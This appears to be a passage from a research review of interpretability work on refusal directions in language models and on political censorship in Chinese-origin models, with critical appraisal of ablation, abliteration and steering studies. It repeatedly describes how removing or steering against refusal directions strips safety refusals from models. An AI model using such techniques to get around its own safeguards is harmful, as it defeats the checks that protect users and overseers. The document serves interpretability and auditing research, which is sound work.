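Removing directions showed clearer differences. Without a safety direction, the model stopped refusing most safety-related requests, but it still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond its abilities or addressed to it as a person. In a separate test on pooled prompts, removing any single category's direction reversed at most 14% of Gemma's refusals, while removing one direction computed from all 11 categories reversed 81%. Removing Gemma's general safety direction reversed only 2% of refusals in the pool, which fits poorly with the first test.

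Geometry can explain why the mixed direction did so much more. Suppose all 11 directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with one another, because each combines the same common component with a part of its own. Removing one of them takes away only half of a hidden state that lies along the common component. Removing their average takes away 92% of it, because the separate parts mostly cancel out. So a single direction can control many kinds of refusal even if each kind has its own direction.

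Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern with sparse autoencoders. A small core of features was active across many kinds of refusal, and a larger set appeared in only one or a few. The larger set included features linked to legal disclaimers and to replies such as "I don't understand".

### A common decision with different reasons

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals due to missing knowledge with those made for safety reasons, using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. A set might include a request for a fictional person's phone number, a request for a real person's private number, and an answerable version of each. In six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

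To measure the overlap, the researchers split each direction into a part along the line midway between the two, with a length of 0.92 to 0.95, and a remainder of 0.32 to 0.39. The midway lengths make the overlap look larger than it is, because even two unrelated directions at right angles would each have a length of 0.71 along that line. Probes give better evidence for a common component. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, a probe on the common part scored about 0.45 higher than a shuffled-label baseline, compared with 0.11 higher for a probe on the remainder.

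In a version of Llama 3 8B that the researchers had trained further on both kinds of refusal, the common direction also favoured "sorry" and "regret" at the last layer and suppressed "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two refusal directions separated words such as "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy", and this difference became pronounced only in the final layers. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

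Prompts that differ in only one respect help to isolate such components. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) used pairs of such prompts to find directions for abstention in Qwen3-4B. One pair matched the ambiguous question "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" with a version that names the 2006 film, and similar pairs covered unknown facts and harmful requests. Steering along the direction for one kind of abstention also affected the other kinds. Directions from these pairs had larger effects than directions from unrelated collections of prompts, the type of data Arditi and colleagues used.

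The common component may not extend to every language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that the English refusal direction closely matched the Belarusian one but not those for Bashkir, Tajik or Yoruba. In Bashkir, the refusal signal also peaked at later layers, so a comparison at a single layer would have missed it. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found that whether two models expressed a refusal also depended on a direction for the character the model adopts, which was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction.

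### How a model refuses, and whether it judges a request harmful

Unmodified models vary the tone of their refusals. For example, *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found the most empathy and apology in refusals about suicide and self-harm. Joad and colleagues induced such differences by steering. They asked a model how to steal money from an old lady. When they steered it along the direction for requests that treat it as human, it responded that it was an AI and couldn't steal. When they steered it along a safety direction, it called the theft illegal and immoral. The effect was strongest in Gemma. In Llama and Qwen, even the first direction mostly produced safety language.

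Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tried to change only the form of a refusal. They asked Gemma 2 9B for its hidden instructions. The model normally refuses this request by talking about itself as a language model. When they added the direction that separates harmful requests from ordinary questions, the model still refused more than 80% of the time, but its use of words and phrases about danger and harm rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions of the same size gave rates of 1.13 to 2.16.

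The experiment used only ten such prompts, and one of them accounted for more than half of the average before steering. The increase was broad, since every reply contained such language after steering. But the word list included stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase came from more formulaic refusals. Steering in the opposite direction, from harm toward self-description, had a much smaller effect.

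Khindkar and Povarova also removed sets of sparse-autoencoder features. When they removed features linked to harmful requests, refusals of those requests fell from 100% to 55%, while the model kept refusing to reveal its instructions. When they removed features linked to questions about the model itself, refusals of those questions fell from 100% to 35%, while the model still refused 95% of harmful requests. The second drop is partly an artefact of measurement because, according to an AI judge, most of the lost refusals had turned into evasions that still disclosed little. Counting set phrases can therefore make refusal seem to have vanished when only its wording has changed.

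Models also represent harm separately from refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared hidden states at two points in the prompt. At the last token of the user's request, harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model refused them. At the last token of the full prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, requests clustered by whether the model refused them.

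Zhao and colleagues described a user who wants to bake a cake and asked the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". They measured a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2, and *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports 0.16 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS.

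Zhao and colleagues infer that the refusal direction triggers words of refusal without changing the model's judgment of harm. The cake question can't fully establish this, because "No" is a word of refusal. A direction that makes such words more likely would produce "No" even if the judgment had changed, and adding it did produce "No" when the user wanted to make a bomb. The test does show that the two directions are different, because they push the same answer in opposite ways. So a model can stop refusing and still represent a request as harmful.

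### How both claims can be true

A toy model shows how one direction can pass the tests for necessity and sufficiency even when several produce the behaviour. Suppose a model refuses whenever its scores along three perpendicular directions add up to more than 5. A harmful request scores 2 on each, for a total of 6, so the model refuses. Removing any one of the directions lowers the total to 4, and the model answers. Adding 6 along any one of them to a harmless request makes the model refuse. Three research teams could each study a different direction and report that refusal depends on it.

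A request that scores 3 on each direction has a total of 9. Removing one direction leaves a total of 6, so the model still refuses. This resembles the refusals that remained in the experiments of Joad and colleagues. Removing the direction (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), which points equally along all three, brings the total to zero for every request, because the total depends only on the score along that direction. A difference of means between harmful and harmless requests would find this direction.

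For chat models of up to about 10 billion parameters, the evidence therefore supports the claim that one direction is enough to control refusal, even though the model uses several to arrive at it. The 2024 experiments support the claim about control in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but the later studies mostly used smaller models, so it isn't clear how many directions contribute in larger ones.

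### Why refusal may be an easy case

The toy model depends on a threshold, and refusal has something like one because a model mostly either declines or answers. A modest internal change can therefore flip the outcome. Political leanings, however, vary by degree. If three directions each contributed 2 points to a left-leaning score of 6, removing one would leave a score of 4, only a somewhat weaker lean. What a model should do once a stance is completely removed is also unclear. A model without refusal answers the question, but a model without a stance on the minimum wage could balance the arguments, pick a side at random or repeat the most common view in its training text.

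Refusals also start in recognisable ways. For four of the five model families, Arditi and colleagues could estimate the chance of a refusal from the probability of a single first token, such as the "I" of "I cannot". Because each token a model writes depends on the ones before it, a direction that changes the opening can change the entire reply. An essay on the minimum wage has no such opening, and may begin with the same neutral sentence whichever side it later favours. Forced-choice questions do produce a short answer, but a direction that changes this answer may merely favour "yes" rather than a political position.

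Finally, developers train chat models heavily to distinguish requests they should answer from requests they should decline. This training could concentrate refusal in a few directions, although none of these experiments varied the training to test that. Political stances cover taxes, abortion, immigration and many other issues, each with its own facts and vocabulary. A model may learn them from many kinds of text and feedback, with no single distinction common to all of them.

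Moral judgment is an intermediate case. A verdict on whether an act is wrong can be nearly binary, but moral advice has no stock opening and often requires weighing considerations such as harm, fairness and loyalty. Political censorship resembles refusal most closely because a censored model often declines to answer, so a single direction is more likely to control censorship than partisan lean.

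## What happens when a political censorship direction is removed

Researchers studying how a model stores a trained stance would ideally pick one that developers clearly trained into it, on questions whose answers anyone can check. Political censorship in Chinese models comes much closer to this ideal than a model's lean on the minimum wage, which may come from its pretraining text and concerns a question where no fact shows which side is right.

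### Why censored models make a natural experiment

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) point out in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* that China's rules for generative AI require conformity with state ideology. They drew 646 topics from China Digital Times, an organisation that keeps an independent archive of material the state censors.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, assembled 90 questions on 12 censored topics and more than 1,500 facts to check the answers against. One question is about the symbols people in China use to remember the 1989 crackdown, and the correct answers include candles and the image of "Tank Man". Other researchers have trained models to hide information and then tried to find it, but Casademunt and colleagues warn that information hidden this way may be stored in an unusually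 narrow part of the model and be too easy to find.

Each censored topic also has uncensored counterparts. For example, Frank paired questions about Xinjiang with questions about the internment of Japanese Americans. A censored model should avoid only the Xinjiang questions, unlike one that avoids all painful history.

Chinese origin alone doesn't make a model a good test case, though. When Frank put 32 such pairs of questions to 38 models, only four were over 20 percentage points more restrictive on the Chinese topics. One was Amazon's Nova, whose behaviour may simply reflect its training data. The gap was within 10 points for 29 models. For Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, it was 9 points, compared with 88 in an earlier version that used eight pairs.

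### Detection, routing and output

Frank describes censorship in three steps. First, the model detects a sensitive topic. Then a learned policy, which Frank calls routing, links the topic to a way of responding. Finally, the model produces an output, which may be a refusal, the official line, a deflection or a factual answer. In Frank's account, post-training adds the routing and leaves the knowledge in place. Tam proposes a similar thin policy for partisan text.

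Some of the best evidence for a separate routing step comes from unedited models. GLM-Z1-9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately in English, but in Chinese it refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. The model clearly encoded the facts, so the language of the question must have changed whether it gave them. Yi-1.5-9B detects sensitive topics but censors very little. Probes could identify these topics from its hidden states, but it refused none of the questions in English and only 6% in Chinese.

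Microsoft's Phi-4-mini also refused some questions about China, but only those with provocative wording, such as one that called Xi Jinping a dictator. The censored models refused even to say what happened at Tiananmen Square. Counting refusals would not distinguish these two policies.

The three steps describe behaviour, and Frank acknowledges that other internal arrangements could produce the same results. The ablation meant to test this account targets only the detection step, because the direction Frank removes separates sensitive topics from other topics. If removing it stops the censorship, that signal is needed to trigger the policy. This doesn't show where the model stores the policy or whether the policy is compact.

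### Removing the direction from four models

At each layer, Frank computed the political direction as the difference between the model's mean activations on 24 questions about censored topics and on 24 matched questions. Frank tested Qwen3-8B, Zhipu's GLM-4-9B, Phi-4-mini and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, a much smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. For comparison, Frank also removed a safety direction, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

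The edited models answered questions on eight censored topics, with wordings that ranged from neutral to provocative. Ablation worked best at roughly 40% to 65% of the models' depth, although probes could detect the topic in much earlier layers. This is consistent with a process in which early layers represent the topic and later ones determine how the model responds.

Human raters sorted the answers. Frank reports the Qwen3-8B results separately and pools the other models in a panel with 32 answers per condition:

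| Type of answer | Panel, unedited | Panel, political direction removed | Panel, safety direction removed | Qwen3-8B, political direction removed | Qwen3-8B, safety direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 47% | 53% | 44% | 1% | 0% |
| Partly accurate | 16% | 22% | 34% | 0% | 13% |
| Evasive | 19% | 13% | 16% | 1% | 23% |
| Wrong event or date, topic lost, or garbled | 16% | 13% | 6% | 92% | 23% |

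Frank concludes that in three of the four models the direction signals that the censorship policy applies, so removing it lets the model answer. In Qwen3-8B the direction also seems to carry knowledge of the topic, so removing it takes away what the model needs to answer.

### How much the ablation changed

The panel gives little support for the first half of that conclusion. Accurate answers rose from 15 of 32 to 17. Counting partly accurate answers too, the total rose from 20 to 24, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Removing the safety direction, which was built from requests about fraud and violence, produced 25 accurate or partly accurate answers, so removing the political direction did no better. The panel mostly shows that these models answered well both before and after the edit.

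There was little censorship to remove. The unedited panel's percentages allow for at most one outright refusal among 32 answers. Two of the three successful models are also poor examples of Chinese censorship, because Phi-4-mini is American and GLM-4-9B answered accurately 88% of the time even when asked in Chinese.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B is a better test, but mainly in Chinese. Human raters found propaganda in 78% of its Chinese answers and rated none fully accurate. In English, it refused none of the 32 sensitive questions. The most informative experiment would remove the political direction while this model answers in Chinese. Frank's Chinese-language ablations removed only control directions, and the number of answers containing propaganda stayed at 29 of 64 across four models.

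Qwen3-8B refused more often, so its refusals offer a stronger test. Removing a direction computed only from questions about Tiananmen cut refusals of such questions from about 100% to zero. Removing a direction computed from all eight topics eliminated only about four of 17 refusals on the 72 prompts from the control tests, while removing any control direction changed at most two answers. The complete elimination of refusals therefore seems to depend on a narrow direction, which makes the comparison with the controls less impressive.

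A later experiment helps explain the difference. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, gave Qwen3-8B 120 political prompts in 15 categories. The model refused only nine, including all eight about Tiananmen. If only one topic reliably triggers refusal, an average over many topics mostly captures what they share, such as a connection to China, and only faintly captures the trigger. The successful ablation may have removed a marker for Tiananmen rather than one for censored politics in general.

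In the same work, Frank looked for the parts of the model that turn detection into refusal. Qwen3-8B's attention layers contain 1,152 units called heads. Frank found one in the middle layers that attended to the sensitive word in a political prompt and to punctuation in the matched harmless prompt. Switching it off reduced how much five of six later heads contributed to refusal. But replacing its output with that from the harmless prompt closed only 1.1% of the gap between the two prompts, measured by how likely the model was to give the harmless prompt's answer. The head appears to be a small trigger for a process that many other components carry out.

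A test on harmful requests also suggests that one direction may reflect the combined effect of many components. Phi-4-mini refused all 33 requests that human raters checked, and still refused 32 after an intervention on its trigger head. Intervening on ten heads across several layers reduced the number of refusals to 8.

### Why Qwen3-8B turned Tiananmen into Pearl Harbor

After ablation of the political direction, Qwen3-8B described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, a brief period in the 1950s when Mao invited criticism of the party. Frank reports that 72% of 96 answers were confabulations, meaning they contained invented or misplaced content. Of all the answers, 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date and 14% lost the topic. Another 19% were garbled.

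Frank takes this as evidence of entanglement and uses the safety direction as the comparison, because none of the 48 answers gave a wrong event after that direction was removed.

The strength of the intervention could also explain these answers. They come from the sweep of strengths from 2 to 20, all of which reverse the component instead of just removing it. Most refusals survived a strength of 2 and disappeared at 8. The political direction points from the matched topics toward the censored Chinese ones, so strongly reversing it would move the model toward history unrelated to Chinese politics, such as Pearl Harbor or Waterloo. The model could make these substitutions even if its knowledge of Tiananmen were stored elsewhere and intact.

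The comparison with the safety direction can't show which of the two explanations is right. That direction doesn't distinguish Chinese history from other history, so neither explanation implies that removing it would swap one event for another. Removing the political direction at a strength of exactly 1 would be more informative, provided the researchers also asked plain factual questions about the same events. Another useful control would be a direction for an uncensored subject, such as one that separates French battles from other battles. If a push of the same strength along that direction also replaced one event with another, the confabulations would be weak evidence about censorship.

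### How political and safety directions relate

Political censorship and safety training both lead to refusals, so Frank compared their directions in five models to see whether they share a mechanism. The safety direction was estimated from 120 pairs of prompts. The two directions were nearly orthogonal in Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B and Phi-4-mini, with cosine similarities between −0.03 and 0.06 at every depth. In Yi-1.5-9B, the similarity was also close to zero in all but the earliest layers.

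GLM-4-9B may be an exception, but only for a few narrow topics. The similarity was 0.93 in its early layers and fell to about zero in its late ones. When Frank computed the political direction from a broader set of questions, the early similarity was only 0.16 (95% interval −0.16 to 0.30).

Frank interprets the low similarities between the censorship and safety directions as a sign that most of these models keep censorship and safety separate. But both directions distinguish between topics, not between refusing and answering. Directions for topics as different as Tibet and credit-card fraud could be unrelated even if the model used the same later components to refuse both. Frank reports that removing the safety direction from Qwen3-8B also partly disrupted its political censorship, even though the two directions had a similarity of about 0.05. After the removal, 35% of answers were still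 refusals and none was fully accurate.

*Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) tests this more directly, using a direction computed from the models' own decisions. It compared prompts that Qwen models refused with prompts they answered, and steered the models away from refusal. An AI judge counted answers that followed the official line as refusals. By that measure, the refusal rate of an 80-billion-parameter model on 340 sensitive questions about China fell from 92% to 24%, while it still refused 99% of harmful requests. But in two 4-billion-parameter models, refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 78% and from 99% to 55%.

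García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that small models represent all kinds of refusal in similar ways, while larger models can represent them separately. That is plausible, but the result for the 80-billion-parameter model came from the best of eight set-ups. With the other seven, the same model refused only 81% to 92% of harmful requests. How cleanly political refusals separate from safety refusals therefore depends on both the model and how researchers compute the direction. The experiments didn't check whether the new answers were true.

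Political directions from one model don't seem to work in another. Those of Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B had a cosine similarity of 0.004, and removing Qwen's direction from GLM changed GLM's refusals from 5 of 48 to 4. Frank infers that each laboratory's models learn their own routing. The experiment is too weak to support that inference, because separately trained models have no reason to use the same coordinates. The 500th number in one model's hidden state may have nothing to do with the 500th number in another's, so two models could organise censorship identically and still produce these results. To test the inference, researchers would first have to learn a mapping between the two models' hidden states.

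### From refusing to repeating the official line

Removing refusals matters less if a model censors mainly by what it writes. Frank compared three generations of Qwen on 16 sensitive questions in Chinese. An AI judge scored the answers that weren't refusals from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda):

| Model | Release | Refusals | Average propaganda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
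| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

The same judge scored answers on the matched Western topics at about 1. Frank concludes that steering (the use of official narratives) has replaced refusal as the main form of control. He also concludes that the most heavily censored models would pass an audit that counts only refusals.

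The warning about audits is well founded, but the evidence for a trend is weak. Refusals rose before they fell, and the fall was only four questions. The 2024 model already scored 4.33, so official language was the main form of control from the start. Frank also notes that nobody has checked the scores of 5.00 against human ratings, and that two of the Qwen3.5-9B answers were short scripts that the judge classified as close to refusals.

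Larger models may not follow the pattern either. Casademunt and colleagues tested the 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 on their own questions. It refused 19% of them and contradicted at least one known fact in 44% of its responses, so it still used both methods, although the two sets of questions differ too much for a direct comparison. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar shift in models that process images as well as text.

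### Skipped reasoning in DeepSeek models

DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller models trained on its outputs normally write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) found that the models often skip this step on political topics, and named the behavior "thought suppression". They tested three of the smaller models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. These models skipped their reasoning on 60% to 75% of 1,455 politically sensitive prompts, compared with 2% to 5% of harmful requests.

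The models' responses are better evidence than the cosine similarities that political censorship and safety training produce different policies. The models usually reasoned before responding to harmful requests, sometimes citing their guidelines as a reason to decline, but they mostly answered political requests without reasoning first. The 7-billion-parameter model answered about 44% of the sensitive prompts with no reasoning and no refusal phrase, and many of these answers followed the government's position.

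Suppressed reasoning is easy to measure, because the model's first token after the marker that opens its reasoning shows whether it will reason. Cyberey and Evans scored each prompt by the difference between the probability of stopping at once and the probability of continuing, and used the scores to compute a direction for suppressed reasoning. When they steered the 7-billion-parameter model against this direction, it began to reason again and could list reasons why the Tiananmen crackdown is a taboo subject in China, including government censorship.

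The results on Taiwan are harder to interpret. The unedited model upheld Beijing's position that there is only one China. With moderate steering it acknowledged that the matter is complex, and with stronger steering it called Taiwan an independent nation. The model must have already learned the facts that explain the Tiananmen taboo, but Taiwan's status is a contested political question, so the last answer might be a view that censorship had hidden or a product of the steering itself. Cyberey and Evans present such answers as examples and don't count how often steering recovers accurate information.

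In their experiments on ordinary refusal, setting the component along a refusal direction to a neutral reference value left eight chat models refusing about half the time. Refusals became rare only when the steering went past neutral, toward compliance, which is why researchers are tempted to steer so strongly.

The full-size DeepSeek-R1 shows a different gap between reasoning and answer. Qiu and colleagues sent it their 646 topics through DeepSeek's online service. Twelve returned an error or a blank reply, possibly because of a filter outside the model. For another 72 topics, about 11%, the reasoning contained key terms from the prompt but the final answer contained none of them. Matching words is a crude measure, since an answer can discuss an event without naming it. Still, the model had evidently begun to reason about the topic before producing an answer that left it out.

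### Testing for hidden knowledge

The ablations and the examples don't establish how much a censored model knows. Casademunt and colleagues measured this by checking each answer against their list of facts. They also tested two Qwen models from which other developers had removed the ordinary refusal direction, which is not specific to China.

| Measure | Qwen3-32B, unedited | Qwen3-32B, abliterated | Qwen3-VL-8B, unedited | Qwen3-VL-8B, abliterated |
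|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts that the average response mentions | 44.9% | 61.2% | 14.1% | 24.5% |
| Responses that contradict a known fact | 36.6% | 23.4% | 45.4% | 57.8% |
| Refusals | 6.4% | 0.8% | 17.6% | 0.6% |

Both edited models revealed more facts, which weighs against the idea that censorship and knowledge are inseparable throughout the Qwen family. Ablation may not explain all of the improvement, because the developers lightly fine-tuned the edited models afterward to repair any damage, and Casademunt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary chat data could itself make a censored model more truthful. But their results may also understate the effect of abliteration, because they chose questions that Qwen3-32B tended to answer falsely rather than refuse. They expect abliteration to do much better on questions the model always refuses.

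Other methods recovered more facts. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on honesty examples unrelated to the censored topics, then asked each question ten times. For 73% of the known facts, the model stated the fact correctly more often than it contradicted it, compared with 26% before fine-tuning. The training examples contained none of these facts, so the model must have learned them earlier and kept them through its censorship training. This is much stronger evidence for hidden knowledge than the two extra accurate answers in Frank's panel, although no method eliminated false answers.

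The models could also detect many of their own falsehoods. When researchers presented Qwen3-32B with its own answers as if another model had written them, it distinguished truthful from untruthful ones with a balanced accuracy of 86% (guessing would give 50%). The uncensored GPT-4.1 mini reached 92% on the same task. So Qwen3-32B had much of the information it needed to identify the false answers it had produced.

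Abliteration lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's refusal rate by 17 percentage points but raised the share of its responses containing a falsehood by 12 points. The model probably gave false answers to many of the questions it had previously refused. In work on Taiwan, Ko likewise found that political bias remained after the refusals were gone.

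## Political positions that remain after refusals are removed

Once a censored model stops refusing, it may give the facts or repeat the official line. Ko measured which happens on questions about Taiwan by comparing two models with abliterated versions published by other developers. The models were Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, from the American company NVIDIA, which has 74 billion parameters and uses 9 billion at a time, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

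### Scoring opposing statements

The test has 22 pairs of opposing statements. Sixteen pairs concern Taiwan's status, with one statement matching the position of the Republic of China (ROC), which governs Taiwan, and the other matching that of the People's Republic of China (PRC). Three pairs concern the 1989 crackdown. The other three are controls about other countries, for example whether New Zealand elects its own government or is governed by Australia. Ko presented every statement in English, in Traditional Chinese characters and in Simplified Chinese characters. Software converted the Traditional version to Simplified character by character, so both versions contain the same words.

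Ko asked about each statement in three phrasings and averaged P(yes) across them. The score for each pair is the ROC statement's average minus the PRC statement's, so positive scores favour the ROC side and negative scores favour the PRC side.

One pair sets "Taiwan is not part of the People's Republic of China" against "Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China". In Traditional characters, the unedited Qwen affirmed both statements, with P(yes) values of 0.68 and 0.92 and a pair score of −0.23. After abliteration the values were 0.28 and 0.77, and the pair score was −0.48 (Ko subtracts before rounding). The pair score thus moved toward Beijing's position, although P(yes) for the second statement, taken alone, moved away from it.

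### A change of position in only one model

The average scores on the 16 pairs about Taiwan's status were:

| Model | Traditional | Simplified | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, unedited | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Bolt, abliterated | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
| Qwen, unedited | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, abliterated | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |

With the 1989 pairs included, abliteration raised Bolt's scores by only 0.05 to 0.06. It mostly made the model more likely to answer yes, raising P(yes) by about 0.1 on ROC statements and 0.04 on PRC statements. When Ko asked direct questions in Traditional characters, abliteration made Bolt more likely to affirm both that Taiwan is a country (from 0.22 to 0.51) and that it is part of the PRC (from 0.42 to 0.60). In a pilot that asked each question once, the answer to the PRC question had changed from "no" to "yes". Ko took this as a sign that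 refusal training was hiding a pro-Beijing stance, but dropped the idea after the full experiment.

Bolt's small change is weak evidence that political positions remain after refusals are removed, because the unedited model refused only once in 243 open answers. The edit was also incomplete, since according to its documentation it removed only about half of the refusal direction's component in 28 of the 100 matrices it changed.

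Abliteration can affect a model's answers even when the model would not have refused. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) used a decision task that the unedited models never refused. Abliteration made a Gemma model less confident in its decisions and a Qwen model more confident. Bolt's greater tendency to answer "yes" may be a similar side effect.

The change in Ko's Qwen model was much larger. Its scores on the Taiwan and 1989 pairs rose by 0.30 in Traditional characters, 0.25 in Simplified characters and 0.38 in English. In the two Chinese scripts, most of the rise came from a fall in "yes" answers to PRC statements, so a greater tendency to agree can't explain it.

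Scores rose most for the statements about 1989. In Traditional characters, the unedited Qwen gave nearly the same P(yes) to the statement that the army fired on civilians (0.57) and to its denial (0.58). After abliteration, the pair score was +0.63. Ko suggests that developers trained Qwen's refusals and its pro-Beijing behaviour together, so removing the refusals also removed some of that behaviour. Another possibility is that a strong tendency to refuse had disrupted the forced "yes" or "no" answers, and that after abliteration the answers reflected what the model had already learned about 1989 in training.

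### What abliteration left in place

The unedited Qwen refused in 26 of 243 open answers, including 23 of the 27 about 1989. The abliterated model refused in none. Some scripted political language also disappeared. The phrase "an inalienable part of China", or a close variant, appeared near the start of 160 answers before the edit and 85 afterward. The unedited model answered 42 of 81 Traditional-character prompts in Simplified characters, and the abliterated model did so 12 times.

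The abliterated Qwen still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the PRC. Its probability of answering "yes" was 0.77 in Traditional characters, 0.98 in Simplified characters and 0.80 in English. It also kept using official names for the events of 1989, such as "political turmoil", without attribution, whereas Bolt attributed such terms to the Chinese government or to hardliners when it used them.

Bolt had an evasion of its own, which it used equally often with and without abliteration. When asked in Chinese whether it supports Taiwan's independence, it usually replied with one sentence saying that NVIDIA researchers had trained it. It gave this reply in Simplified characters even when the question was in Traditional ones, and never gave it in English. A model can therefore avoid a political question without relying on the refusal direction.

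The wording of the questions makes Qwen's remaining position harder to interpret. Ko restated the 16 pairs using "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" in place of "Taiwan" and the PRC's full name, and every model's score rose by 0.10 to 0.33 in every script. The abliterated Qwen's P(yes) for Taiwan being part of the PRC fell from 0.77 to 0.33 in Traditional characters and from 0.80 to 0.09 in English, but only from 0.98 to 0.80 in Simplified characters.

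Some of the original "yes" answers may therefore reflect a memorised formula. Official texts constantly repeat that Taiwan is part of China, but Beijing has little reason to claim that the Republic of China is part of the PRC, because it holds that the Republic of China ceased to exist in 1949. But memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because when asked directly whether the Republic of China (Taiwan) is a sovereign state, the abliterated Qwen gave "yes" a probability of at most 0.12 in any script.

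### Why the script of the question matters

Changing the script moved Bolt's average score by 0.53, about ten times as much as abliteration did. On one pair, about whether Taiwan is under PRC jurisdiction or belongs to the PRC, the unedited Bolt scored +0.75 in Traditional characters and −0.84 in Simplified ones. All four models scored between +0.92 and +0.99 on the control pairs in every script, so poor understanding of Simplified Chinese can't explain the difference.

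Ko's numbers show that script matters far more than abliteration in Bolt, but they don't support Ko's conclusion that the same is true of Qwen. In the unedited Qwen, the gap between scripts was 0.29, about the same size as the effect of abliteration. The gap was 0.35 after abliteration, so the edit raised Qwen's scores without making them consistent across scripts.

Ko's earlier study, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), used only Traditional characters and predicted that even Western models would lean more toward Beijing in Simplified characters. Bolt fits that prediction. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found a similar dependence on language. In English, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high each gave at most two propagandistic answers out of 1,200. In Chinese both gave more, and DeepSeek-R1 gave about 1.5 times as many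 as o3-mini-high. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* found that, in models that process images, Chinese prompts roughly tripled the odds of official framing, whatever the model's origin.

A plausible explanation is that the script indicates where a text comes from. Most writing about Taiwan in Simplified characters comes from mainland China, so a model that learns to predict such text would also learn its usual political framing. Ko looked for this pattern in 740,000 Chinese web documents from FineWeb-2, a public collection for pretraining models. Among documents that mention Taiwan, terms typical of PRC framing appeared in 14.5% of those in Simplified characters and 3.9% of those in Traditional characters. Terms that treat the ROC as a state appeared in 4.5% of the Simplified documents and 11.4% of the Traditional ones. The split remained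 when Ko compared documents from the same type of web domain.

This audit shows only that the explanation is possible, because more than 80% of the documents about Taiwan contained no such term and FineWeb-2 isn't the training data of either model. Waight, Yang and colleagues provide stronger evidence in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026). They continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on Chinese state media. After only 6,400 documents, its answers to Chinese prompts about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. The effect spread to other languages, most strongly to those with writing systems similar to Chinese.

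Pretraining can therefore produce this kind of political lean without refusal training. It is less clear whether this happened in Bolt. NVIDIA's documentation lists some post-training data generated by Chinese models, and Ko notes that the script gap could also come from the larger model that NVIDIA derived Bolt from.

### Steering the script gap and the stance

If one direction carried the effect of the script, adding it to the hidden states should make Bolt answer Simplified questions as it answers Traditional ones. To test this on the abliterated Bolt, Ko averaged the difference between hidden states for the Traditional and Simplified versions of each prompt in half of the restated pairs, then removed the component that also appeared in the control pairs. The resulting direction separated the two scripts in the other half of the restated pairs at every recorded layer between 20 and 80.

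Adding the average difference between scripts barely changed the model's answers. The Simplified score on the held-out pairs stayed within 0.03 of its starting value of +0.35, and the 0.39 gap between scripts changed by at most 0.02. When 100 times the average difference was added, the model failed even the control pairs.

Here too, researchers can detect information along a direction that has little effect on behaviour. This doesn't show that the script's influence is spread throughout the model, because all the reported interventions began at layer 37 of 88 or later, when the script may already have shaped the answer. Ko also reported no strengths between 6 and 100, and added the direction but never ablated it.

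Ko also computed a second direction, for the stance itself, by following each statement with an answer that takes the ROC side or one that takes the PRC side and averaging the difference between the hidden states at the two answers. "Yes" and "no" appeared equally often on both sides, so a general tendency to agree cancelled out. Ko chose the layer and strength on separate pairs, using a rule set in advance, and then tested the direction on eight new pairs. Scores rose by 0.05 in Traditional characters, 0.06 in Simplified characters and 0.04 in English, though the interval for English included zero.

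Subtracting the same direction lowered the new scores by 0.07 to 0.11, and doubling the strength lowered them by 0.18 to 0.21. Ko concludes that the stance moves away from the ROC position more easily than toward it, partly because the scores started at +0.65 to +0.79 and had little room to rise.

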